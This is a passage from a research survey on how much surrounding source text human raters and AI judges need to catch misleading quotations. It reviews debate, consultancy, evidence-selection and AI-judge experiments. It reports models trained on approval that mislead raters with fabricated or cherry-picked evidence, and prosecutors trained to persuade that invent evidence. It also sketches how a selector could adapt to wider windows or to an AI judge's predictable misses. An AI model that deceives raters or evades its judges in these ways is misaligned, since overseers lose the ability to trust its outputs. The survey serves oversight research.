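The risk is greater when a system has learned what raters approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers. They then trained it further to score well with a reward model that imitated human verdicts. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with the full text on screen and three minutes per answer. On questions the model got wrong both before and after this further training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Some of the new arguments contained fabricated evidence, and others used cherry-picked real evidence. A word-for-word check of quotations could catch only the fabricated evidence.

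The reward model had learned from people who judged without a time limit, so the system could mislead hurried raters without being trained on their judgments. Wen and colleagues' judges could always consult any correcting text the story contained. But in three minutes they could read less than a fifth of a typical story, and the researchers did not test whether a longer limit or a shorter text would have reduced the damage.

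### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether a rater who approves a misleading excerpt lacked time or lacked context. To find out, researchers would have to show raters the same fair and misleading excerpts alone, in their paragraphs and in the full text, with short and generous time limits for each. Missing context would explain errors that raters still made when they had plenty of time but only the excerpt, while haste would explain errors that disappeared when raters with the full text got more time.

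In Parrish and colleagues' experiment with a 90-second limit, judges always had access to the full text. Their later pilot included excerpts alone with unlimited time, but they published no accuracies for it. In other debate experiments, judges never have access to the source. None of the QuALITY experiments tested an excerpt shown with only its surrounding paragraph, although this may be the most practical window for a rating task. The researchers also didn't label which excerpts lose or change their meaning out of context, so even a difference in accuracy between windows would not show how many misquotations raters had caught.

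More recent work on time limits doesn't cover judging long stories with quoted excerpts. *In a Hurry* gave web searchers two, five or eight minutes, or no limit, and tested four ways of displaying results, one without snippets. The time limit affected performance considerably, and its effect did not depend on the display. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied whether people had enough time to write essays with help from a language model.

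The missing experiment would be practical to run. Researchers would need roughly 1,250 independent verdicts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, about the improvement that excerpts gave hurried judges. At 90 seconds per verdict, each condition would take about 31 hours of judging.

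## Experiments in which the excerpts are chosen to persuade

A selector can quote a text persuasively without understanding it, as long as it can predict the rater's verdict and try enough excerpts. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, using RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese students. Each question about a passage has one right answer and three wrong ones that teachers wrote to look plausible.

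The researchers gave each selector one of the four answers to support, right or wrong. The basic selector follows a greedy rule. It shows a judge model (a network trained to answer the exam questions) the question with a single sentence from the passage, and records the probability that the model gives to the assigned answer. After trying every sentence, it keeps the one with the highest probability. To add another, it tries each remaining sentence together with those it has kept:

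next sentence = the s that maximises p(assigned answer | kept sentences + s, question, options)

The rule is greedy because it never reconsiders a sentence it has kept. It picks three sentences from an 18-sentence passage in about 50 trials, while testing every possible set of three would take 816.

Almost any text contains something such a selector can use. One of the paper's examples is a short conversation about the future, from a second set of exams called DREAM. Three selectors each had to support a different answer about its topic (computers, people's imagination, or possible changes). Each found a sentence that made the judge model more than 99% confident in that selector's answer.

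### What one chosen sentence does to readers

Perez and colleagues then gave people a question, its four options and one chosen sentence, without the passage. The most persuasive selector on RACE was a network trained to predict how each sentence would affect the judge model, without running the judge on every sentence. The last row of the table comes from a separate test in which people read the full passage. Its wrong-answer figure is their error rate divided equally among the three wrong answers.

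| What people read | Chose a given wrong answer | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 15.8% | 52.5% |
| One sentence picked to support that answer | 31.1% | 74.6% |
| Full passage | 5.9% | 82.3% |

One well-chosen sentence roughly doubled the share of people who picked a wrong answer. Sentences selected by hand worked about as well, at 30.4%. Right answers were still much easier to support.

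The full passages evidently contained enough information to keep most readers from being swayed by these sentences. But people who read the full passage did not see the selector's sentence marked as evidence, and the passages were only about 18 sentences long. Showing raters an entire source is less practical when it is a 200-page report.

Trying every sentence on the same judge model persuaded fewer people, with 28.4% choosing the wrong answer and 68.4% the right one. Perez and colleagues suggest that an exhaustive search can find sentences that exploit a quirk of the judge model but don't persuade people. A system like GopherCite, which shows the draft its reward model scores highest, may choose some drafts that exploit its reward model in the same way. But a reward model trained on human ratings probably shares more of the raters' weaknesses.

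Competition between selectors made the excerpts more useful. When each answer had a selector adding sentences to a shared pool, people who read only the pool answered 73.2% of the RACE questions correctly. They saw an average of 3.3 sentences out of 18.2. Accuracy was 73.5% with sentences that a person had picked without favouring any answer, and 61.8% with the same number of sentences from the start of the passage. The 73.2% came from two simple selectors that matched the wording of each answer. With selectors designed to convince a neural network, accuracy was between 65.7% and 72.4%.

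### A game with four or six pixels

Readers in the study by Perez and colleagues saw either selected sentences or the full text. An experiment can show how selection changes with the amount shown only if the selector chooses again for each amount. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) did this in a game with images.

In one experiment, two players see a handwritten digit that the judge, a small neural network, can't see. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing single pixels from the pen strokes until the judge has four or six, and then the judge decides. Neither player can fake a pixel, so the pixels resemble verified quotations. Irving and colleagues trained a separate judge for each number of pixels, using pixels picked at random, and then had software search for each player's best moves against that judge.

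| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar not tied to one digit | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the software plays a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the liar succeeds by winning any one of them. Even so, committing to a digit in advance made lying much harder. An AI answer makes a similar commitment when it ties each quotation to a precise claim, but not when the claim is vague.

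Two extra pixels helped the judge in every version, even though the liar could plan around them. Against a liar who had committed to a digit, they removed a quarter of the errors. This is better evidence for letting both sides of a debate quote more than for showing raters a wider window around each quotation. The players chose every pixel, and the honest player chose half of them. An ordinary AI answer has no honest opponent, and no one picks the words around a quotation one by one.

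Successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. A 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels. The honest player couldn't show the blank space where the rest of an 8 should have been. Quotations have the same weakness, since an excerpt can't prove that a story never mentions something, such as bounty hunters.

### Judges who never see the source

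In most debate experiments with text, judges see the excerpts and nothing around them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions from QuALITY, the collection of long stories described above, and kept the stories from the judges. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, wrote up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation, so one round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

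The comparison was consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for an answer that is right half the time. Consultants had twice as much space per turn as debaters, so judges could see as much text per round as in a debate. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

Consultancies revealed more of the story than debates did, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5%. The extra quotations may not have caused any errors, because judges could prolong a session when they were unsure. But a dishonest consultant chose those quotations too, and could keep leaving out the passage that mattered.

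Michael and colleagues reviewed the mistakes, about 25 in each protocol. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater had not used important evidence when it was needed.

They don't report how far the withheld evidence was from the passages the consultants quoted, so it is unclear what a wider window would have revealed. Showing judges half of a story would have required adding more than seven times each quotation's length in surrounding text, even if no windows overlapped. The stories are roughly 5,000 words long, so reading half of one takes over ten minutes.

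*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human advocates with language models. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo drafted 16 arguments and a preference model picked the most persuasive. Judges saw a transcript of at most 900 words in which software had marked the verified quotations. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% without a transcript.

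Khan and colleagues also examined all 161 wrong verdicts, some of which had several causes:

| Cause | Consultancy mistakes | Debate mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from the dishonest consultant | 74% | not applicable |
| Advocate for the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence in it | 11% | 25% |

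Judges often asked a consultant for evidence against the consultant's own answer. If the consultant gave none, the judge couldn't tell whether the story contained none or the consultant was hiding it. Showing a fixed amount of text around each quote would at least have given judges some text that the consultant had not chosen word by word.

Neither study's list of errors has a category for quotations whose meaning changes out of context. Some errors may have involved a missing hedge or a misattribution, but the categories don't separate these from other misleading arguments. The most common problem in consultancies was that the advocate left out a whole passage.

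The quotations seem to have helped judges more than they hurt them. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was more accurate with only the quotations than with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only the arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

As the preference model chose from more drafts, the AI judge became less accurate in consultancies and more accurate in debates. A developer who improves an answering system by picking the draft that raters like best is in the same situation as in the consultancies, because no opponent is there to object.

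### Systems trained to win approval

The model that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval, described in the previous section, persuaded people to accept more wrong answers. The effect was nearly the same when they used a second reward model, trained on general preferences between chatbot answers, with acceptance of wrong answers rising from 46.7% to 70.2%. People typically used the full three minutes before and after the model was trained, so the increase was not due to spending less time.

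A later critique casts doubt on what caused this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument. The model in training received stories cut to fewer than 500 tokens, and in about 87% of cases the cut version didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can still learn to sound right even though it can't learn to be right. Wen and colleagues' first author replied that the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study hadn't seen the story either, but those judges had verified quotations and often an opposing advocate.

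Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave the full story to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the story from the reward model and cut it for the model in training, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

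This comparison is the best evidence here on what happens when a system is retrained after a change in how much of the source its judge can see. When the full story was available, the same kind of training made the answers more accurate. But the system being judged also gained access to the story, so the judge's added access may account for only part of the improvement. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, and they tested only the full story and no story at all, not any amount in between.

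Training for persuasion can still encourage distortion even when the evidence is available. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade another model, acting as juror, to convict. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's estimate moved towards conviction.

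After 100 training steps, the prosecutors misrepresented the listed evidence more often and invented more evidence. Against a juror who started out sceptical, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Nearly every game against the sceptical juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% of games against one who started out neutral.

Wei and colleagues got the best balance of honesty and persuasiveness by combining instructions on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples, and penalties for dishonest ones. Improving the models' ability to recognise fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

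Other recent work has mostly hidden the source from judges. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for instance, develops debate strategies on QuALITY stories with a judge that sees only the transcript. It tests how persuasion changes as the advocates improve, but does not vary how much of the source the judge sees.

### How a selector could adapt to longer windows

If a developer switches from showing raters the excerpt alone to showing the paragraph that contains it, and keeps training the system on their verdicts, the system might adapt. The experiments above support some steps in that adaptation, and the others are inferences.

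Perez and colleagues found that each of their selectors was most convincing to the judge model it had been optimised against. The greedy rule scores whatever text the judge receives, so if the judge received each sentence with its paragraph, the rule would favour sentences that remain convincing in that context, without changing the selector's design.

**Quoting where the correction is far away (inferred).** With paragraph windows, a selector quoting Pettifer could replace the Station Road line with "Brighter lamps make a road safer." It could learn to do this just from which excerpts raters approve, without detecting the disavowal.

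A selector may have plenty of passages whose critical sentences fall outside the context shown to raters. In Athar and Teufel's data, showing one sentence on each side of a citation would miss 39% of the critical sentences they marked nearby. If a selector had three usable passages, each with one critical sentence distributed as in that data, the formula 1 − F(w)^m, with F(w) = 0.61 and m = 3, would give a 77% chance that at least one of those sentences is hidden from raters. None of the persuasion experiments measured how far the chosen excerpts were from their corrections, so no one has observed a selector choosing excerpts this way.

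**Choosing passages whose surrounding text seems to support them (inferred).** A wider window could make a misleading excerpt more convincing. For instance, the rest of Pettifer's opening paragraph seems to support the line about brighter lamps. Court judgments and review articles often describe a view at length before rejecting it, and a selector could quote from the middle of such a description.

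Some indirect evidence suggests that a selector could sway raters by choosing excerpts whose surrounding text supports the same answer. In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, each extra excerpt supporting an answer made judges more likely to choose it. Supportive surrounding text could have a similar effect, and raters might trust it more because the selector didn't appear to choose it.

In both QuALITY experiments, which showed excerpts alone, dishonest consultants left out passages that would have exposed them. This tactic would presumably also work with wider windows, which would reveal an omitted passage only if it happened to be close to a quotation. A consultant who knew the width could quote from a different part of the story.

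Wei and colleagues found that arguments were more dishonest when an AI juror's initial opinion made it harder to persuade. They did not vary how much text the juror saw, so applying this result to longer windows is an inference. If a wide window made raters reject more quotations, a system might respond by misdescribing the quotations in its own words.

A longer window could also encourage a system to be honest. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the selector which answer to defend. A system that chooses its own answers has a reason to choose true ones, because the RACE results show that they are easier to support. If a longer window makes wrong answers even harder to defend, the easiest way for the system to adapt may be to give the right answer instead. This won't help on questions where the system can't work out the truth, or where raters strongly prefer a false answer.

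None of these studies chose new excerpts for each width of surrounding text. Irving and colleagues came close, because they recomputed the players' moves for four and six pixels. Khan and colleagues had their models write new arguments for limits of 80–110 words and 300–350 words. In this trial and the others with GPT-4 models, people's accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%. But in both studies, the advocates supplied the additional material.

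Perez and colleagues' rule would make the missing experiment fairly easy to set up. Researchers could apply the rule three times, with a judge model that sees each candidate sentence alone, in its paragraph or in its section, and then show people all three sets of excerpts at all three widths. Results for excerpts chosen for the sentence window but displayed in their paragraphs would show how much a wider window helps before the selector adapts, and results for excerpts both chosen and displayed in their paragraphs would show how much of that benefit remains afterwards. The sources would have to be much longer than RACE passages, because short passages leave little text out of view where a correction could appear.

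### When an opponent can quote the omitted lines

Raters may not need a wide window if an opposing advocate can quote whatever the selector left out. An opponent could answer the misleading claim about Pettifer's view by quoting "I do not accept it" and the sentence before it, so the rater would not have to read the full section. In Michael and colleagues' interface, a side panel listed the quotations in story order, so judges could see how the two sides' excerpts fitted together.

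Sessions in that study also saved reading time, averaging about 1,000 words, or roughly four minutes, compared with about 21 minutes for an average story. Debate gave 84% accuracy, and Michael and colleagues estimate that about 92.5% was the most anyone could achieve, given the ambiguities in the questions.

An opponent can help the judge without quoting anything. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters needed fewer quotations than consultants because a claim becomes more credible when the other side fails to refute it. Irving and colleagues describe the same effect in an informal game about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each player can reveal one pixel, and a player who doesn't use that pixel to refute a claim about the picture effectively concedes the point.

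The order of turns also matters. In the digit game, when the liar wasn't tied to one digit and the judge saw four pixels, the honest player won 68.4% of games moving second and 51.0% moving first. An opponent should therefore get to reply after seeing the selector's excerpt.

But an opponent has to find the right line, and often doesn't. In both QuALITY studies, the most common cause of debate mistakes was that the honest side used evidence poorly. Better models might find the line more often, but they would also be better at defending the wrong answer. A dishonest debater can also build an argument so long and complicated that the honest side has no short rebuttal, a difficulty that Barnes and Christiano identified and that *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes.

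The judge also has to use the line once it is on the screen. In 38% of the debate mistakes in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. AI judges can give the wrong verdict even when they can recognise that the evidence conflicts. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four AI judges 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence, and told them to report such conflicts. They still declared between 21.3% and 48.0% of the claims simply supported or refuted. When Xu asked again in a fresh conversation, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

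The evidence on whether debate helps is mixed. With GPT-4 as the advocate, Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. Parrish and colleagues found no clear benefit from arguments when judges could look at the story. Michael and colleagues got a better result with human debaters, which they attribute to longer debates, judges who couldn't read the story, and the chance to ask questions.

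Results from 2026 are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a critic's objections can help a weaker judge produce training rewards for a stronger model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people improved their verdicts through debate but weaker AI judges did not. If the second finding holds, a developer can't assume that an opponent who helps human raters will also help the AI judge that replaces them.

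Many people check AI answers without an opponent to argue against them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. A developer could still add an opponent during training, when raters' verdicts shape the system, even if users later see only one side.

An opponent who is rewarded for winning may also quote out of context. Suppose an answer correctly says that the council's records don't show fewer collisions on Mill Road. The opponent could reply with the verified quotation "the new lamps reduced collisions on Mill Road", and the honest side would have to use a turn to supply the start of the sentence, which the opponent left out. Always showing full sentences would prevent this and add less than two seconds of reading.

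## AI judges shown part or all of the source

Reading time limits how much text a developer can show a person, but it matters far less for an AI judge, which can read a long report in seconds. A developer could therefore give the AI judge the whole source and show people only a short window around the quote. Whether this works depends on how well AI judges use the extra text and whether they can pick out the few sentences a human rater needs to see.

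Studies of AI judges usually count both the errors a judge flags and its **false positives**, the sound claims it flags by mistake. **Recall** is the share of errors that the judge flags, so the catch rate F(w) × r(w) in the model above is a recall. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall, so some studies instead report **balanced accuracy**, the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone. Flagging everything and flagging nothing both score 0.5, the same as guessing.

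### A tenth of the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) has the most direct test of how much of the source to show. It uses RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers to questions about retrieved passages, in which people have marked the errors. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the AI answered that the passages didn't say. An AI judge that saw only the answer found no error. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price range per square foot.

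Kumar and colleagues varied how much of the source they showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as it judged 166 answers, 33 of them free of errors. To make a shorter version, they picked the three source sentences nearest to each claim in an answer, which came to 11% of the source.

| Source text shown to the judge | Recall | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.927 | 3.36 |
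| The three sentences nearest each claim | 0.908 | 3.73 |
| Everything except those sentences | 0.870 | Nearly three times as many as with the full source |
| All of it, with numbered sentences and a citation required for each complaint | 0.922 | 2.88 |

The judge kept 98% of its full-source recall when it saw only the nearest sentences, but it made about 12 more false complaints across the 33 error-free answers. Kumar and colleagues had decided beforehand that the test would pass only if recall stayed within 0.03 of the full-source level and false positives did not rise, so it failed on false positives.

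The 98% is less impressive beside the third row, where the judge kept 94% of its recall without the nearest sentences. It was probably flagging claims because it couldn't find support for them, and some of those claims happened to be wrong. Similarly, in another test, giving the judge a source from a different question raised recall from 0.607 with no source to 0.761, but it also raised false positives from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The nearest sentences seem to matter mainly because they let the judge accept good claims.

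With news summaries, too, the judge flagged fewer correct sentences as errors when it could read the article (31%, down from 80%), but it also found slightly fewer of the real errors. By contrast, people rating web pages from snippets erred about equally in both directions.

The recall figures also depend on a small language model's labels for whether each complaint pointed at a marked error, and nobody checked those labels by hand. On a larger sample, this method put recall at 65% without the source and 91% with it. A second method, based on overlap with the words the judge quoted, put it at 95% without the source and 92% with it. The test of how much of the source to show was a single run with one judge.

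Kumar and colleagues picked the three sentences by closeness to the claim, not to persuade. This method may work less well for misquotation, because a correction need not resemble the claim it corrects. Suppose the claim is that the new lamps cut collisions on Station Road by a third. Pettifer's sentence about Mill Road shares "new lamps", "collisions" and "Road" with the claim, while the hedge about a single winter shares only "lamps". A search by shared words would therefore rank the irrelevant Mill Road sentence above the hedge, which the rater needs. A search by meaning might do better, but a selector could still look for excerpts whose corrections rank low.

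### Irrelevant text and long documents

Irrelevant text reduced recall only modestly. When Kumar and colleagues mixed the true source with two, five or ten unrelated documents, recall fell from 0.923 to 0.903, 0.887 and 0.873 respectively. A person would need many minutes to read that much added text. The rest of the quoted document is probably harder to ignore than unrelated documents, though, because it is on the same subject as the quote.

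In a collection called HaluEval, seeing the source raised an AI judge's balanced accuracy by 0.21 on short questions but only from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. Showing the judge only five selected pieces of evidence didn't help. Its balanced accuracy went from 0.692 to 0.680, a change that could be due to chance. Asking it to restate the source before judging lowered the score from 0.700 to 0.665.

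The result for judges shown a tenth of the source therefore comes from short retrieved passages. It may not hold for a 200-page report, where a developer would gain the most from cutting the text.

Adding a text that looks helpful can also make an AI judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct, human-written summary beside the news article, the judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, compared with 31% when it had the article alone. It seems to have compared each sentence with the summary, which was easier, and rejected whatever the summary left out. Showing an abstract beside an excerpt helps people understand scientific papers, but it might lead an AI judge to make the same mistake. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

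For passages of moderate length, an AI judge can usually be shown more of the source than a human rater can, and asking it to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint barely reduces its recall.

### The right case but the wrong page

AI judges also make mistakes when the text is short. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) drew on about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Each judge saw a passage with one citation marked, plus the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. It then judged whether the cited text supported the point.

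Verma corrupted the citations in several ways and tested fourteen model configurations. The models caught 93–100% of the errors when an unrelated case replaced the cited one. When only the page number changed, so that the models saw a different page of the same case, they caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

In one example, the passage quotes a case as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the substituted page is about casino competition in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted it and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something to that effect. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with an invented statement of this kind. When the citing passage contained a verbatim quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page in 92% of GPT-5's misses. A word-for-word check would have caught those with very little computation,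 so a developer should run one before using an AI judge.

A judge can raise its catch rate simply by rejecting more citations. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages and Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 36.5%, but GPT-4o also rejected 34.9% of the valid citations, against 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Their balanced accuracies were about 63% and 66%, so the model that caught fewer errors was slightly better at telling good citations from bad ones. Verma also tried a stricter prompt, telling the models to look for the quoted words and check support for the specific claim. This raised the catch rate on court opinions by 10 to 28 points, but it also raised every model's false positive rate, by 1 to 25 points.

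In the casino example, the right page was seven pages earlier, so a judge shown the whole opinion could have found the support and corrected the page number. It would also have had more on-topic text to mistake for support. The legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with the intended labels only 84–88% of the time, so some of the substituted pages may have supported the claim anyway.

### Evidence on both sides

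In Xu's experiment, described in the previous section, the judges saw all the evidence that annotators had gathered on both sides of each claim. F was therefore 1, and every wrong verdict came from how the judges used the text rather than from the window. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

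The dataset's label for these claims covers cherry-picking as well as conflicting evidence. The prompt included instructions to use it for claims that are selectively true or that present something true in a misleading way, along with three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only briefly explained the four possible verdicts, the share of one-sided verdicts rose from 21–48% to 59–64%. Describing misleading omissions in the prompt evidently helps an AI judge catch them.

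Asking the judge to list the evidence for and against before deciding had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on the conflicting claims, but wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. In 18 of the 27 remaining one-sided verdicts, it had listed evidence pointing the other way.

All these rates depend on the dataset's labels. Xu began a check in which two people independently labelled 20 of the claims. They gave the same verdict on 10, and they disagreed on every claim that either marked as conflicting. So some of the AI judges' apparent errors may be reasonable readings of the evidence.

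### People and GPT-4o on the same passages

People and AI judges often disagree even when they see the same short passage. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared their judgments of answers from 45 systems to questions on 36 topics. Each judge saw one sentence of an answer and the first passage that sentence cited, and chose full, partial or no support. The passages were ten sentences long, typically 500 to 1,000 characters, which a person can read in roughly 20 to 40 seconds.

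People judging from scratch chose the same label as GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 pairs from 22 topics. On 4,165 pairs from the other 14 topics, people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and they agreed with it 72% of the time. The label may have alerted them to text they would otherwise have missed, or they may have deferred to it. The topics also differed, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. People still overruled the model on what they took to be serious mistakes, choosing "no support" where GPT-4o had chosen "full support" in 6.3% of cases, about as often as when they worked from scratch (5.9%).

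GPT-4o was more generous than the human judge. In the from-scratch comparison, it gave more credit in 31% of cases and less in 13%. Some of this generosity was justified. Another person reassessed 537 of the disagreements from both conditions and agreed with GPT-4o in about half and with the original human judge in about a third.

Thakur and colleagues found that people sometimes overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of the passage. If they can miss support within ten sentences, they can presumably miss a correction there too. GPT-4o made different mistakes, sometimes ignoring the end of the answer sentence or giving partial credit because the passage was on a similar theme, much as the models in Verma's study accepted the wrong page.

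The team's longer account, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), adds an informal observation that GPT-4o seemed to do better with one cited passage at a time than with several at once.

### Letting software choose the window

An AI judge could help a human rater by choosing which parts of the source to display, but it may select too much. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) tested whether language models could highlight the parts of Wikipedia articles relevant to a query. A smaller model highlighted more than half of the article in 81% of cases in one collection and 70% in another. Highlighting this much gives high recall but would save a rater little reading.

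A scoring rule that penalises extra text has the opposite fault. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives a prompt for scoring a passage from 0 to 4 by how many parts of a question it answers. The prompt lowers the score by one or two points if the passage contains unrelated information. That suits a search system, but a disavowal such as "I do not accept it" answers no part of a question about street lighting. A developer who used this score to trim the window might therefore remove the sentence that corrects the excerpt.

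Both methods look for text relevant to the question or claim. A rater checking a quotation needs text that would change what the excerpt seems to mean, and a model has to search for that text separately.

### Flagging distant corrections

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI judges notice when a clinical note leaves out something from the consultation it records. This resembles checking whether an excerpt leaves out a hedge. The judges saw the full transcript and the note. In 298 cases the researchers had removed a fact from the note, and in 202 they had added or altered one.

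Across eight judge designs, AI judges scored the faulty note lower than an intact copy 79–94% of the time when the fault was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission (50% is chance). Different wording, voting and automatic improvement of the prompt did not make the judges usable for spotting omissions in single notes. People may not share this weakness. In a separate study of planted errors, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

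Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. A version that did this in a single prompt flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. A version with separate steps flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. Both missed omissions when the note restated the fact elsewhere.

For quotations, the equivalent would be for the AI judge to read the whole section and list every sentence that limits, contradicts or attributes to someone else something in it. The judge would then check whether the claim still holds given each listed sentence. Verma's results show that models invent supporting text, and they might invent corrections too, so software could check that the listed sentences appear in the source. The rater would see the excerpt, its paragraph and any flagged sentences.

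Three flagged sentences of 20 words each would take about 15 seconds to read, while a 1,000-word window would take more than four minutes. A false alarm would add a few seconds of reading but need not change the rater's verdict. Missing a correction would be more serious, particularly if raters began to assume that an excerpt with no flags was fair. None of these studies tested such a system on misleading quotations, and the low detection rates in the medical study suggest that it should supplement a fixed window, not replace it.

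### When the judge and the selector miss the same things

A flagging system is less useful against a selector that can predict what the system will miss. In the model above, a selector with ten usable passages gets past a 150-word window 89% of the time. The next table adds an AI judge that flags some corrections outside the window, and assumes the rater notices every correction shown.

| Share of outside corrections that the AI judge flags | Selector's success if it can't predict the misses | Selector's success if it can |
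|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 89% |
| 50% | 45% | 65% |
| 90% | 9% | 18% |

A selector that can predict the misses succeeds twice as often against the better judge. It could learn to predict them if the developer trained it against that judge, much as Perez and colleagues' selectors adapted to their own judge models. It might not need this training if the selector and the judge were the same model.

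Using a judge from another company may help less than it seems. Thakur and colleagues gave their 537 disputed cases to Meta's Llama 3.1. For the cases that people had judged from scratch, its agreement was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the original human judges, where 0 is chance. This suggests that two AI judges are far from independent. It doesn't show that both models were wrong, since the person who reassessed the cases also sided with GPT-4o more often.

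In Xu's panel of three older models, the majority gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims. Of the 27 with complete votes, 14 were unanimous, so no voting rule could have corrected them. In the other 13, one judge declined to take a side and was outvoted by the other two. Letting a single "conflicting" vote block a one-sided verdict lowered the error rate on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%.

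That trade-off would be easier to accept in a flagging system, where one judge's objection only adds a sentence for a person to read. Ideally, the person would record a first verdict before seeing any flags, because someone who hasn't been told where to look may notice a correction that all the AI judges missed.

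## How working systems display context and whether people open it

How much of a source a rater sees depends partly on the screen layout. The main layouts differ in who controls what the rater reads and in what kind of error remains.

| Design | Who decides what the rater sees | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence or passage | The designer sets the width and the selector chooses the place | A correction just past the edge, such as the hedge after Pettifer's Station Road sentence |
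| Quotation highlighted in its page | The rater, by scrolling | A correction on the page that the rater doesn't read |
| Context behind a click | The rater, one excerpt at a time | A misleading excerpt that looks fine, so the rater doesn't click |
| Evidence in steps | Software sets the order and the rater decides when to stop | A correction that comes after the stopping point |
| Excerpt with context added in brackets | The person or model that writes the additions | A correction the writer leaves out, or an addition the writer invents |

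Newman and colleagues' rewritten excerpts, which mark additions with square brackets, are of the last kind. Most products combine two or three of the other kinds.

### What the products show

Anthropic offers developers a feature that attaches quotations to its Claude models' answers. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, software first splits a plain text or PDF document into sentences, and Claude can then cite one sentence or several in a row. Anthropic explains in a separate guide that Claude can't cite anything shorter than a sentence. This rules out the clipped Mill Road quotation, with or without an ellipsis, because any citation that contains "the new lamps reduced collisions" also contains "do not".

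Claude could still cite the Station Road sentence without the hedge that follows it. The feature returns the quoted text, its location and the document's title, but no surrounding text. For plain text, the location is a pair of character positions, so a developer can easily extract the surrounding text from the original document. For a PDF, the location is only a page range, so the developer has to find the quotation within those pages.

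A developer can also make the unit larger by dividing the document into blocks before uploading it. The software doesn't split these blocks further, and each citation covers at least one whole block. Uploading a report with one paragraph per block would give raters a paragraph window, with boundaries the developer set before the model chose what to quote.
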